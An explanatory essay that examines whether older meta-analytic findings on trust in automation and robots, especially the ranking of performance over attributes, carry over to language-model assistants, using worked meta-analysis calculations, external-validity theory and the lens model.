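# Do older meta-analytic findings on trust in machines hold for language-model assistants?

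## Trust, reliance and how studies of them are pooled

Research on trust in automation belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the early work dealt with pilots, plant operators and ships' crews, who had to decide when to leave a task to an automatic system and when to take it back. Researchers later extended it to robots, self-driving cars and, in the last few years, language-model assistants. These are general-purpose chat systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer in free text. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. Older meta-analyses, which average the results of many separate studies, found that a system's performance predicts trust better than its appearance or manner does. Whether the same holds for assistants depends partly on what researchers have meant by trust and partly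 on what an average over many studies can show.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the definition of trust that most later work uses. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They chose "attitude" after reviewing other definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or a behaviour. In the model they borrowed from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance comes at the end of that sequence and means acting on a system's output, whatever the person's attitude. Workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect what people do, so defining trust as behaviour would confuse their effects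 with the effects of trust.

Suppose a paralegal has ten minutes to summarise a long contract. She thinks her assistant is careless with legal text and would not normally use it for this, but nothing else will get the job done in time, so she pastes the contract in and sends the summary on unread. She relies on the assistant completely despite trusting it little. A researcher who logged only her actions would conclude that she trusts it, while one who gave her a questionnaire would conclude that she does not. Trustworthiness, the degree to which the assistant deserves trust, depends on how often it gets contract summaries right, whatever she thinks of it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches that rate. If the assistant is right 95 times in 100, her trust is much too low, although relying on it did her no harm. If it is right 60 times in 100, her low trust is about right, but sending the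 summary unread was a mistake.

Lee and See describe the opposite of her case, in which operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for gaps in both directions. Many studies have found that people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. The evidence for the paralegal's pattern is newer and more limited. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint at the time of the review, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

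Everett and colleagues also separate actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, since a system can have one without the other. Questionnaires tend to mix perceived trustworthiness with trust itself. Many scales add together answers about whether the respondent trusts a system and whether the system is reliable, so the trust score already includes a judgement of performance. When a survey finds that perceived competence (how able users believe a system to be) correlates with trust, some of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

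Lee and See describe two ways calibration can fail. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is an Airbus A320 whose pilots relied on the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They also describe two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than the whole. More trust is not better in itself on any of these measures. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) were still making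 this point in *Trust in automated vehicles* to researchers who aim for maximum trust whatever the technology.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the system does now and has done before, including how reliable it is and whether it can achieve the user's goals. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A driver might trust a navigation app because its arrival times are accurate, because she knows that it reads live traffic data, or because its makers built it for cars and she is driving one. The bases support one another, since a person can estimate performance from an understanding of the process, or guess at the process after watching the performance. They also don't develop in a set order.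 One early theory held that trust in automation starts with predictable behaviour and develops into faith. In a later experiment by Muir and Moray, faith mattered first and predictability last, and operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in that purpose. Lee and See concluded that trust develops from whatever information is available at the time.

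People can use that information without any calculation. Lee and See distinguish three routes to trust. In the analytic route, people weigh evidence about the system. In the analogical route, they place it in a familiar category and trust it as they trust others of its kind. The affective route is how the system makes them feel. Lee and See thought feeling influenced analysis more than the reverse. They also noted, well before chat assistants existed, that good manners in a computer could lead people to put it in the wrong category and form distorted expectations of what it can do. The older framework therefore allowed for manner as well as performance to affect trust, but did not specify how much manner would matter in a given setting.

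Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, sorted the findings of 127 studies from 101 papers into three layers according to where trust comes from. All the studies were experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, culture and personality and exists before any contact with the system. Situational trust depends on the occasion, including the task, the risk, the conditions and how confident the person feels that day. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system itself. It divides into initial learned trust, which people form before use from reputation, news or a manual, and dynamic learned trust, which develops during use.

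Walker and colleagues object that situational and learned trust are hard to separate, since each situation adds to what a person has learned, and that researchers have confused the literature by using the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to distinguish expectations, formed before use, from calibration, which happens during use. They describe an on-road study that illustrates the difference. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system came to omit limitations they had read about in the manual but never encountered on the road. The sample was small and drove only one route, but the result is a reason for caution about learning from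 experience, which corrects trust only where users encounter failures.

### How a meta-analysis works

An antecedent of trust is a factor that precedes it and may raise or lower it. The two kinds that matter most here are performance factors, which concern how well a system does its job (reliability, error rate), and attribute factors, which concern what it is like (human-likeness, personality). Hancock and colleagues drew this distinction for robots in a meta-analysis. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, they found the robot and its performance most strongly associated with trust. A meta-analyst comparing the two kinds of factor across dozens of experiments has to convert every result to a common unit, because one study rates trust from 1 to 7 and another from 0 to 100.

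Meta-analyses express study results in a common unit called an effect size. For studies that relate two quantities that vary by degree, this is usually the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For studies that compare two groups, it is usually d, the difference between the group averages divided by their standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If users of an accurate system rate their trust at 5.2 out of 7 on average, users of a faulty one rate it at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d = (5.2 − 4.6) / 1.2 = 0.5. Small samples make d slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 20 people this lowers d by about 4%, and with several hundred the change is negligible. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of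 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24.

Analysts then average the results, giving larger studies more weight because their estimates are less noisy. They usually convert each correlation r to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), because the sampling error of z depends almost entirely on the sample size, n. The variance of z is about 1/(n − 3), so each study's weight is the inverse, n − 3. Here are three invented studies of how closely trust follows a system's accuracy.

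| Study | Participants (n) | r | Fisher's z | Weight (n − 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 103 | 0.50 | 0.549 | 100 |
| B | 53 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 50 |
| C | 203 | 0.30 | 0.310 | 200 |

Multiplying each z by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the total weight of 350 gives an average z of 0.348, which converts back to r = 0.33. The standard error, which measures how much the average z would vary across different random samples of participants, is 1/√350, or 0.053. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average z and converting back to r gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.42. If researchers repeated the studies and the calculation many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. This interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the relation exists. The studies can still disagree with each other even when the interval is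 narrow.

The three studies in this example do not agree. The calculation so far assumes that they all estimate one true correlation and differ only by chance, but correlations of 0.10 and 0.50 look too far apart for that. Differences between studies beyond what chance would produce are called heterogeneity. A common measure of it, I², estimates the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, and here it is about 73%. An analyst would then switch to a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from study to study and adds that variation to each study's uncertainty. The weights become more equal and the average barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.32, but the confidence interval widens and now runs from 0.11 to 0.50.

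Suppose that studies A and C used warning systems, and that study B used an assistant whose answers the participants could not check. The pooled 0.32 would describe neither situation well, and the only result that bears on assistants would be study B's small, weak one, which on its own cannot exclude zero. With enough studies, an analyst can test whether the two kinds of system differ by pooling each group separately, but three studies are too few to distinguish a real difference from chance.

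Effect sizes also depend on how much experimenters varied each factor. A study comparing systems that are right 95% and 50% of the time will tend to find a larger effect of performance than one comparing systems that are right 95% and 90% of the time. A ranking of performance above appearance therefore partly reflects how strongly researchers varied each.

### How an assistant differs from an alarm, a robot or a classifier

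Researchers can count the errors of an alarm, a warehouse robot or a classifier (a program that assigns items to categories), and users can often see them. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test, picking out an image they had seen before from a distractor, with an automated aid recommending an answer each time. Because every recommendation was right or wrong, the experimenters could follow trust from one trial to the next, and they found that failures changed it more than successes did. A language-model assistant's errors are harder to count. The same system drafts a wedding speech, explains a tax rule and repairs a spreadsheet formula, and no single error rate covers all three tasks. A reply of several hundred words may contain dozens of claims, one of them false but written in the same style as the rest. Users will usually notice a broken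 formula, but they may never discover a mistake in the explanation of the tax rule. Most of the older evidence also comes from specialised systems. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, found that earlier studies which did use consumer settings, or participants who matched the intended users, had not compared trust across domains within the same study.

Lee and See held that trust rests largely on observing what a system does. But much of what users of an assistant observe is surface cues, which are features of an answer they can see without checking it, such as its length, fluency, confidence, warmth and agreement with what they already think. Everett and colleagues suggest that a focus on performance made sense for early systems with limited functions but is too narrow for current ones. *Trust in AI Revisited* describes the frameworks that researchers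 have carried over from automation to AI as "largely theoretical and insufficiently validated". It is therefore an empirical question whether, when people often cannot check a general-purpose assistant's answers, its actual performance still predicts their trust and reliance better than its manner does, or whether they now judge its performance by its manner.

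## Performance factors in the meta-analyses before language models

Reviews of trust in robots before 2011 were descriptive. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled the studies statistically, and later meta-analyses of automation, robots and AI built on their work. They grouped the factors that affect trust by whether they concerned the person, the robot or the surroundings, and divided the robot group into performance and attributes. They ranked performance above attributes, but the reliability of that ranking depends on which factors they put in each group and how many studies each estimate was based on.

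### What the analysts counted as performance

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), a longer report on the same analysis for the US Army, gives the full coding. The performance factors were the robot's behaviour, dependability, reliability, predictability, level of automation, failure rate and number of false alarms. The attributes were human-like features, personality, type of robot, adaptability and proximity to the person.

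Performance here covers more than how well a machine does its job. It includes level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does without a person, and a machine can do a whole task by itself and still do it badly. It also includes behaviour, such as how fast a robot moved. The attribute group is mixed as well, because it includes proximity, for example whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, which has little to do with appearance or manner. Personality is closest to what people would call an assistant's manner, and Hancock and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that politeness in a robot can compensate for low reliability.

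They started from 168 articles and kept 19. They dropped 78 because these concerned trust in something other than a robot, and their rules excluded studies of decision aids, which are programs that recommend a choice and leave the decision to a person. They reasoned that trust in robots might work differently because robots can move about and act on their surroundings. A language-model assistant is much more like a decision aid than a bomb-disposal robot, so the rule excluded the kind of study most relevant to assistants.

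In the remaining studies, researchers almost always measured trust once, by questionnaire, after the interaction. Hancock and colleagues pointed out that people do not always act on the trust they report, and they asked for studies that also measure behaviour. Because they pooled reported trust, their averages are not evidence about reliance or about how trust changes with experience.

### The 2011 figures

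Some of the studies reported correlations and others compared groups in an experiment, so Hancock and colleagues pooled the two kinds separately.

| Factor | r in correlational studies (95% interval) | Studies | d in experiments (95% interval) | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 (none given) | 2 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
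| Person | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 (none given) | 2 |
| Surroundings | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

The claim that performance dominates rests mainly on the correlations. The intervals for performance and attributes are far apart, and the interval for attributes includes zero. Performance also comes out ahead in the experiments, but by a smaller margin.

Converting the experimental results to correlations makes them easier to compare with the correlational studies. By the formula for two equal groups, the d of 0.71 for performance is an r of about 0.33, and the d of 0.47 for attributes is an r of about 0.23. Performance looks equally strong in both kinds of study, but the correlation for attributes rises from 0.03 in the correlational studies to 0.23 in the experiments, which cuts the lead of performance from about 0.3 to about 0.1. Attributes may matter more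 when researchers vary them deliberately, the two sets of studies may have looked at different attributes, or the pooled correlation of 0.03 may be misleading. The individual results in the Army report's appendices suggest that the last two explanations are both true.

### Inside the correlations

The five studies behind the 0.34 disagree widely. When the correlations within each study are averaged, the results are:

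- 0.86 for Tenney, Rogers and Pew, who studied pilots' opinions of cockpit automation
- 0.62 for Biros, Daly and Gunsch, who studied trust in automation during a task of detecting deception
- 0.20 for Looije and colleagues, who studied a robot that helped older adults look after their health
- 0.03 for Ross, whose dissertation concerned trust across several decision aids
- −0.44 for Kidd and Breazeal, who studied how people perceive a robot

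The two highest figures come from studies that do not clearly concern robots, and the other three average slightly below zero. The 0.86 is also a correlation with level of automation, so it is not evidence that pilots had more trust in systems that made fewer mistakes.

Hancock and colleagues estimate that sampling error explains only about 3% of the variation among these results. They cite a rule of thumb that it should explain at least 75% before researchers treat a set of studies as measuring the same thing. Yet their interval of 0.25 to 0.43 is about as narrow as it would be if all five studies estimated one true correlation. Weighting the studies equally on the Fisher's z scale gives 0.34 again, but an interval that accounts for the disagreement between studies runs from about −0.23 to 0.74, which includes zero.

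The published average for attributes, 0.03, is lower than four of the five study averages it summarises (0.73, 0.31, 0.26, 0.12 and −0.01). Weighting the studies equally gives 0.33, almost the same as the performance figure. The lowest average comes from Ross, who supplied 15 of the 22 attribute correlations, nearly all of them close to zero. Ross must have had a large weight in the published average, but readers cannot check this because the appendix gives no sample sizes for individual studies. Equal weighting is not the better method, since it ignores how many people took part, but the 0.31 gap between performance and attributes is not a firm finding if it closes when the weights change.

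The attribute group also combines two sets of correlations that differed in size. Fourteen concern human-like features and average about 0.03, which pulled the group's average down. Five concern robot personality and average 0.36, about the same as performance, but they come from three studies and range from −0.48 to 0.73, too scattered to establish much. A text assistant has a manner but usually no body, so personality is the part of the group that matters for it.

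### Inside the experiments

Experiments are normally better evidence of cause than correlations, because the researcher decides who gets the reliable robot and who gets the faulty one. But the experimental ranking here is weaker than the correlational one, mainly because its performance figure comes from only two studies. Hancock and colleagues acknowledged that this may make the figure unstable, but noted that both studies found sizeable effects.

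Ross's dissertation, one of the two studies, compared more and less reliable systems. Its nine comparisons average 0.71 and range from −0.08 to 1.12. In the other study, Tsui, Desai and Yanco varied how a robot behaved and examined trust from the point of view of bystanders. Their main performance result was that people trusted slow robots more than fast ones. That may be a sensible reaction to a machine moving nearby, but it doesn't show how accuracy affects trust. The experimental case that reliability raises trust in robots more than attributes do therefore depends only on Ross's dissertation.

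The eight attribute experiments are more varied, and few of them concern a robot's appearance or manner. Three varied proximity and found that people trusted a robot in the room more than one they watched remotely. Three compared types of robot, or a robot with a person. The remaining two, by de Ruyter and colleagues and by Heerink and colleagues, concern the robot's manner. De Ruyter's participants trusted a socially unintelligent robot more than a socially intelligent one (d = −0.43). Hancock and colleagues coded the Heerink study under adaptability but note that its participants also trusted a less social robot more.

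Averaging can also understate how much an attribute matters when the attribute has no natural direction, because positive and negative effects partly cancel. Reliability has a direction, since 90% correct is better than 60%, so a positive d always means that participants trusted the better system more. Type of robot has none. Tsui, Desai and Yanco's six comparisons of type gave d values of −0.94, −0.78, −0.72, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.10. These average only −0.27, although type clearly mattered to their participants.

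The 0.71 has no reported interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the two studies' combined 554 participants. If the participants had formed two equal groups, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 0.54 to 0.88, which overlaps the 0.28 to 0.65 for attributes. If the two figures are independent, the difference of 0.24 between them has an interval of about −0.01 to 0.49. Real differences between studies would widen this interval.

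Ross's study shows a clearer advantage for performance. Changing the system's reliability shifted trust by 0.71 on average, and changing the type of robot shifted it by 0.06. The same people measured both effects with the same kind of questionnaire, so the comparison is fairer than one between different laboratories. The result still depends on how much the systems differed in reliability compared with how much the robots differed from each other.

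### Four things called performance

In Ross's dissertation, the experimental comparisons of reliability average 0.71, but the nine correlations that Hancock and colleagues took from it, also labelled "reliability", average about −0.02. The label presumably covered different measurements. Researchers use "performance" or "reliability" for at least four things, which can vary separately.

**Manipulated reliability** is the error rate that an experimenter builds into a system, for instance by making one version right 90% of the time and another 80%. It is a property of the system, and users may not know it.

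**Errors the user sees** are the failures a person notices. An experiment can make every failure visible, as the memory test with an automated aid did, but elsewhere a user may learn only a few outcomes. Someone who checks five answers from the system that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of finding no mistakes (0.8⁵). With the 90% system the chance is 59%, so many users of both systems would see the same perfect record.

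**Stated reliability** is what a manual, a label, a colleague or an experimenter tells the user about how reliable a machine is. This information can be wrong, and it can determine whether people use the machine before they have any contact with it. Hancock and colleagues describe armed robots that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007, which soldiers never used in the field because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements. They add that other military robots have stayed in their boxes, often because operators had already heard of their bad reputation, so few of those operators can have seen an error themselves.

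**Perceived reliability** is the user's judgement of how reliable a system is, usually given on a questionnaire. The errors users see and the reliability figures they are given affect this judgement, and so can anything else about the system, including how it looks or talks. Questionnaires tend to mix perceived reliability with trust itself.

A system's actual reliability can change users' trust only if they have some evidence of it, such as errors they notice or a stated figure. When manipulated reliability raises trust in an experiment, the participants must have had such evidence. The performance category in the 2011 analysis combines manipulated and perceived reliability. It includes Ross's experimental comparisons, which belong to the first kind, and a study of pilots' opinions, which belongs to the second. The appendices name each antecedent but do not record how participants learned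 about it. Hancock and colleagues called for research comparing what people perceive with what robots can actually do.

Users who cannot check an assistant's answers have to judge its reliability by what others say and by how competent it seems. Trust could therefore stay strongly correlated with perceived reliability even if its correlation with actual reliability became weak.

### Later meta-analyses of automation, robots and AI

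*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), from the same research programme, extended the analysis to automation in general. It covered 30 studies with 164 comparisons between groups and 16 studies with 63 correlations. The pooled correlation with trust was 0.41 for automation-related factors and 0.16 for human-related ones, but in the comparisons between groups the two effects were nearly equal (g = 0.53 and 0.49, respectively).

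These figures compare machine factors with human ones. They don't compare performance with attributes, which the 2011 scheme counts together as machine factors, so the 0.41 doesn't show that performance matters more than appearance. Machine factors also have a clear lead over human ones only in the correlations, whereas in 2011 the experiments had shown a large lead as well.

Pooled averages can change a lot as studies accumulate, as the one for human factors did. In 2011 its pooled experimental effect was −0.02, from two studies with results of 0.01 and −0.88, an average that requires almost all the weight to fall on the first. Five years later, with automation included and many more comparisons, it was 0.49. Hancock and colleagues had warned in 2011 that their small human effects might reflect a lack of studies, and the later figure suggests they were right.

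Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the findings on robots in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They confirmed the three broad categories of human, robot and context, and identified more individual factors that significantly influence trust. The summary of their findings does not rank the robot factors, so it supports the classification but adds no support for the 2011 ranking of performance over attributes.

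Of the earlier meta-analyses, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) covered the systems closest to language-model assistants. Kaplan and colleagues pooled data from 65 articles and examined whether results differed between chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body. Every category of factors they examined predicted trust significantly, including AI performance and AI attributes. Reliability and anthropomorphism (human-likeness) were among the significant individual factors, and they concluded that some factors that influence trust are unrelated to how the AI performs.

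A significant effect is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it may still be small, and two significant effects may differ greatly in size. Their summary doesn't rank reliability against human-likeness or separate out the results for chatbots, so it supports only the modest claim that both kinds of factor matter. It still weakens any interpretation of the 2011 correlations that treats attributes as hardly mattering. The chatbots in these studies also predate ChatGPT. Many followed scripts or chose from prepared replies, and users could often tell when one had failed to understand a question.

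Hancock (2021) wrote in *Trust in AI*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Academies, that reliability "remains critical", but he asked how anyone would establish objective levels of it. He called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and observed that a meta-analysis is only as useful as the studies in it. He also noted that designers could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems. That is possible only if some of the factors in the model raise trust whether or not the system deserves it.

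### How much dominance the numbers support

Performance is the leading factor, but even taken at face value, its correlation with reported trust is moderate. A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for about 12% of the variation in reported trust (0.34 squared). The rest comes from other factors, including errors in measuring trust.

In the experimental studies, performance had an effect on trust of d = 0.71. If trust scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who used the better-performing robot would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who used the worse one about 69 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. For attributes, a d of 0.47 gives 63 times in 100. Designers who had to choose between the two would do slightly better to improve performance, but would be unwise to ignore attributes. Hancock and colleagues reached much the same practical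 conclusion, calling performance and attributes together the "primary drivers" of trust.

There is fairly good evidence that people report more trust in a machine when researchers make it clearly more reliable and users can find this out. Reliability plausibly affects trust more than human-like looks do, and the main direct evidence for this is Ross's dissertation. Whether it also affects trust more than the machine's manner is nearly untested. Only two experiments in the 2011 set compared more and less social robots, and the few correlations for personality were about as high as those for performance. None of the pooled figures covers a system that writes fluent answers its users cannot check.

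## What it means for the finding to transfer

The pooled figures come from studies of robots, cockpit automation, decision aids and early chatbots. Applying them to ChatGPT or Claude assumes that a relationship measured on one set of systems, tasks and users holds for another. Methodologists call this external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, quotes a common definition: "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes".

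Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, distinguish generalising a result from transporting it. Researchers generalise a result when the people they studied are part of the target population, as when a doctor applies a cancer trial with no African American participants to a clinic that treats everyone. They transport a result when the study population lies at least partly outside the target population, as when applying findings from teaching hospitals to community clinics. The older findings on trust need transporting, because none of them covers current assistants. Degtiar and Rose list four ways a study can differ from its target, and the older trust research differs from its target in all four.

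| What can differ | A typical older study | An assistant in everyday use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | Recruited participants or trained operators | Anyone with a phone |
| Setting | One task, often with visible failures | Many tasks, with few answers checked |
| Treatment | A fixed error rate, such as 10% or 20% | A new model, or a new kind of question |
| Outcome | Trust reported once, on a questionnaire | Trust and reliance over months |

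Most statistical methods for transferring results adjust only for differences between subjects, for instance by giving older participants more weight. They assume that the other three kinds of difference don't matter, but those are the main concern here.

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish between whether the sign of an effect transfers and whether its size does. Transferring the sign requires weaker assumptions, so it is easier to show that greater accuracy increases trust in assistants than to show that it increases trust by as much as it did for robots.

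### Three claims inside one finding

The older finding that performance predicts trust best contains three claims, and evidence for one often gets cited for another.

- The perception claim is that perceived competence predicts trust. People who think a system is good at its job trust it more.
- The accuracy claim is that real accuracy moves trust. If a system starts making fewer mistakes, people come to trust it more.
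- The ranking claim is that performance outweighs attributes such as human-likeness or personality.

The perception claim relates two things in the same person's mind, so it is the most likely to hold for a new technology. The accuracy claim is causal and relates a fact about the system to the user's state of mind. Ross's experiments are the best support for the accuracy claim in the 2011 robot analysis.

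The ranking claim has a stricter condition for transfer than the other two because it compares the sizes of two effects, whose order could change even if their signs carried over. It is also ambiguous, because "performance" can mean real or perceived accuracy.

### The argument for transfer

Someone who thinks that all three claims hold for assistants can argue from four premises.

1. Users see how well the system does.
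2. Its errors resemble the errors that researchers have studied.
3. One reliability figure describes it.
4. Designers and experimenters can vary its attributes without changing its performance.

If all four premises were true, using an assistant would be roughly like using an automated aid in one of the older experiments, and there would be little reason to expect a different result. Each is partly true, but each faces an objection.

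Users of an assistant notice some of its mistakes, such as a broken spreadsheet formula, but miss many others, and mistakes they never learn about cannot lower their trust. They could learn about its accuracy from published test scores, but *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a few personal experiences affect lay people's judgement of a system more than results from large-scale testing do. The objection can also be stated statistically. Degtiar and Rose require that every kind of case that changes the size of an effect has some chance of appearing in the study. If being able to check answers changes how much accuracy affects trust, researchers need data on people who could not check them.

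Degtiar and Rose also require the treatment to be the same version in both populations. People usually notice when an alarm misses a fire or rings without one, but an assistant can invent a court ruling with a plausible name and date. A study in which an alarm's error rate falls from 20% to 10% may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when an assistant's error rate falls by the same amount. How poor a guide it is depends on whether people react differently to invented facts than to missed alarms.

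One accuracy figure may not adequately describe even a specialised tool. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a program that classifies melanoma correctly 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both want at least 90% accuracy, they should reach opposite conclusions about whether the program is good enough. A language-model assistant's accuracy varies across subjects as well as across people, and a user who has seen it write good emails may trust it on tax. Researchers therefore have to specify the task before they can define a correlation between accuracy and trust.

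The last premise fits robots well. Schlicker and colleagues point out that designers could make any system human-like, whatever it can do. An engineer can change a robot's face without changing its gripper. But an assistant's manner and its work are both in the text it writes. Rewriting "the deadline is 5 April" as "I think the deadline is in early April" makes the reply sound less sure, and it also changes the claim, since the second version would still be right if the date were the 6th. Experimenters can still study manner by varying only the tone and keeping the facts fixed. But developers train manner and accuracy into the same model, so adjusting one may alter the other.

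The perception claim depends on none of these four premises. The accuracy claim requires that users see results, and the size of the effect also depends on whether errors and tasks are comparable. The ranking claim depends on all four premises.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people use cues to judge things they cannot observe directly. Someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes, for example, may conclude that the person is extraverted. The quality of such a judgement depends on cue validity, which is how strongly a cue goes with the real quality, and cue use, which is how strongly the judge's opinion follows the cue. If colourful clothes have nothing to do with extraversion and the judge gives them a lot of weight, the judgement will be poor.

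Schlicker and colleagues apply this model to AI, where the cues include a system's outputs, its interface, a reported accuracy figure and a company logo. They call a cue's validity its "relevance" and people's use of it "utilization". They add that the cue must also be available to the user and that the user must notice it. In their example, human-likeness may have no relevance to what a system can do, but people use it heavily.

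The model makes it possible to calculate how well users can judge accuracy. If the cues are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between accuracy and perceived accuracy is the sum, over all cues, of validity times use. Here are invented figures for two groups of users, one that often finds out whether an answer was right and one that almost never does.

| Cue | Validity | Use, with feedback | Use, without feedback |
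| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results of checked answers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fluency | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Length | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correlation of accuracy with perceived accuracy | | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With feedback, the sum is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.60. Without it, users lose the best cue and rely on fluency and length instead, so the sum is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.10. A real calculation would be more complicated because real cues overlap. Long answers may also be fluent, for example.

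*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes a similar standard for designers. A cue is warranted only if it reflects the ability, intentions or processes it seems to indicate. Researchers can test this by varying the quality the cue is supposed to reflect and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. When that quality is accuracy, the experiment directly tests the accuracy claim.

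### Why trust can follow perception and not accuracy

Let A be an assistant's accuracy on a kind of question, P the accuracy a user perceives, and T the user's trust. Put all three on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the correlation between two of them is the average of their product. Trust can then be written as

T = bP + e

where e is everything else that affects trust and is uncorrelated with P. Multiplying both sides by P and averaging gives r(P, T) = b. Multiplying by A instead gives r(A, T) = b × r(A, P) + the average of A × e. If accuracy affects trust only through perceived accuracy, and nothing else that affects trust goes along with accuracy, the last term is zero. This leaves

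r(accuracy, trust) = r(accuracy, perceived accuracy) × r(perceived accuracy, trust)

Suppose that perceived accuracy correlates with trust at 0.6 in both groups of users, and that real accuracy correlates with perceived accuracy at 0.6 with feedback and 0.1 without it. The correlation between real accuracy and trust is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with feedback and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 without it. A researcher who had only a questionnaire about competence and trust would find the same strong relation in both groups and could not tell them apart. A study would need about 60 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36 at the 5% significance level, and about 2,200 to detect one of 0.06. The claim about perceived accuracy can therefore hold while the claim about real accuracy fails for practical purposes.

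The ranking claim can reverse in the same example. If fluency also affects trust only through perceived accuracy, its correlation with trust is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with feedback and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 without. With feedback, actual accuracy correlates with trust more strongly than fluency does (0.36 versus 0.24), but without feedback it correlates much less strongly (0.06 versus 0.48). Perceived accuracy, at 0.6, correlates with trust more strongly than fluency does in both groups. A survey could therefore report that competence matters more than manner among people who judge the assistant's competence almost entirely by its manner.

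If the formula's assumptions fail, the product will most likely be too high. Warmth may lead people both to rate an assistant as more accurate and to trust it more, without being related to its real accuracy. If warmth accounted for 0.2 of the 0.6 link between perceived accuracy and trust, the true figure with feedback would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 rather than 0.36. Questionnaires that measure perceived accuracy and trust with nearly the same questions also inflate the product. The product would usually be too low if accuracy also affected trust without changing what the user believes about the system, but it is hard to think of a way that could happen.

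Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, reach a similar result without assuming that the relations are straight lines. They draw a causal diagram of a finding and mark every link that may differ between two populations. If every link carries a mark, nothing learned in the first population helps with the second. If only some do, researchers can sometimes keep the unmarked links and measure the others again. One of their examples is a drug that affects a disease partly through a biological marker, where the drug's effect on the marker changes between the original trial and the new population. Replacing the drug with accuracy, the marker with perceived accuracy and the disease with trust, their formula becomes

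P\*(trust | do(accuracy)) = Σ P(trust | do(accuracy), perceived accuracy) × P\*(perceived accuracy | accuracy)

The star marks the new population, "do" means that an experimenter sets the value, and the sum runs over the levels of perceived accuracy. Suppose older experiments show that 80% of people who think a system is accurate trust it, compared with 30% of those who don't. If 90% of users think a good system is accurate and 30% think a bad one is, 75% trust the good system and 45% trust the bad one. Now suppose that 75% of users think a good assistant is accurate and 70% think a bad one is. With the same trust rates, 67.5% trust the good assistant and 65% trust the bad one, so the gap in trust shrinks from 30 points to 2.5.

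This suggests that researchers could save work by measuring how well users can tell good assistants from bad ones and relying on the older findings for the rest, instead of repeating every older experiment. This works only if perceived accuracy leads to trust in the same way as before, which may not be true if people also trust an assistant because they like talking to it.

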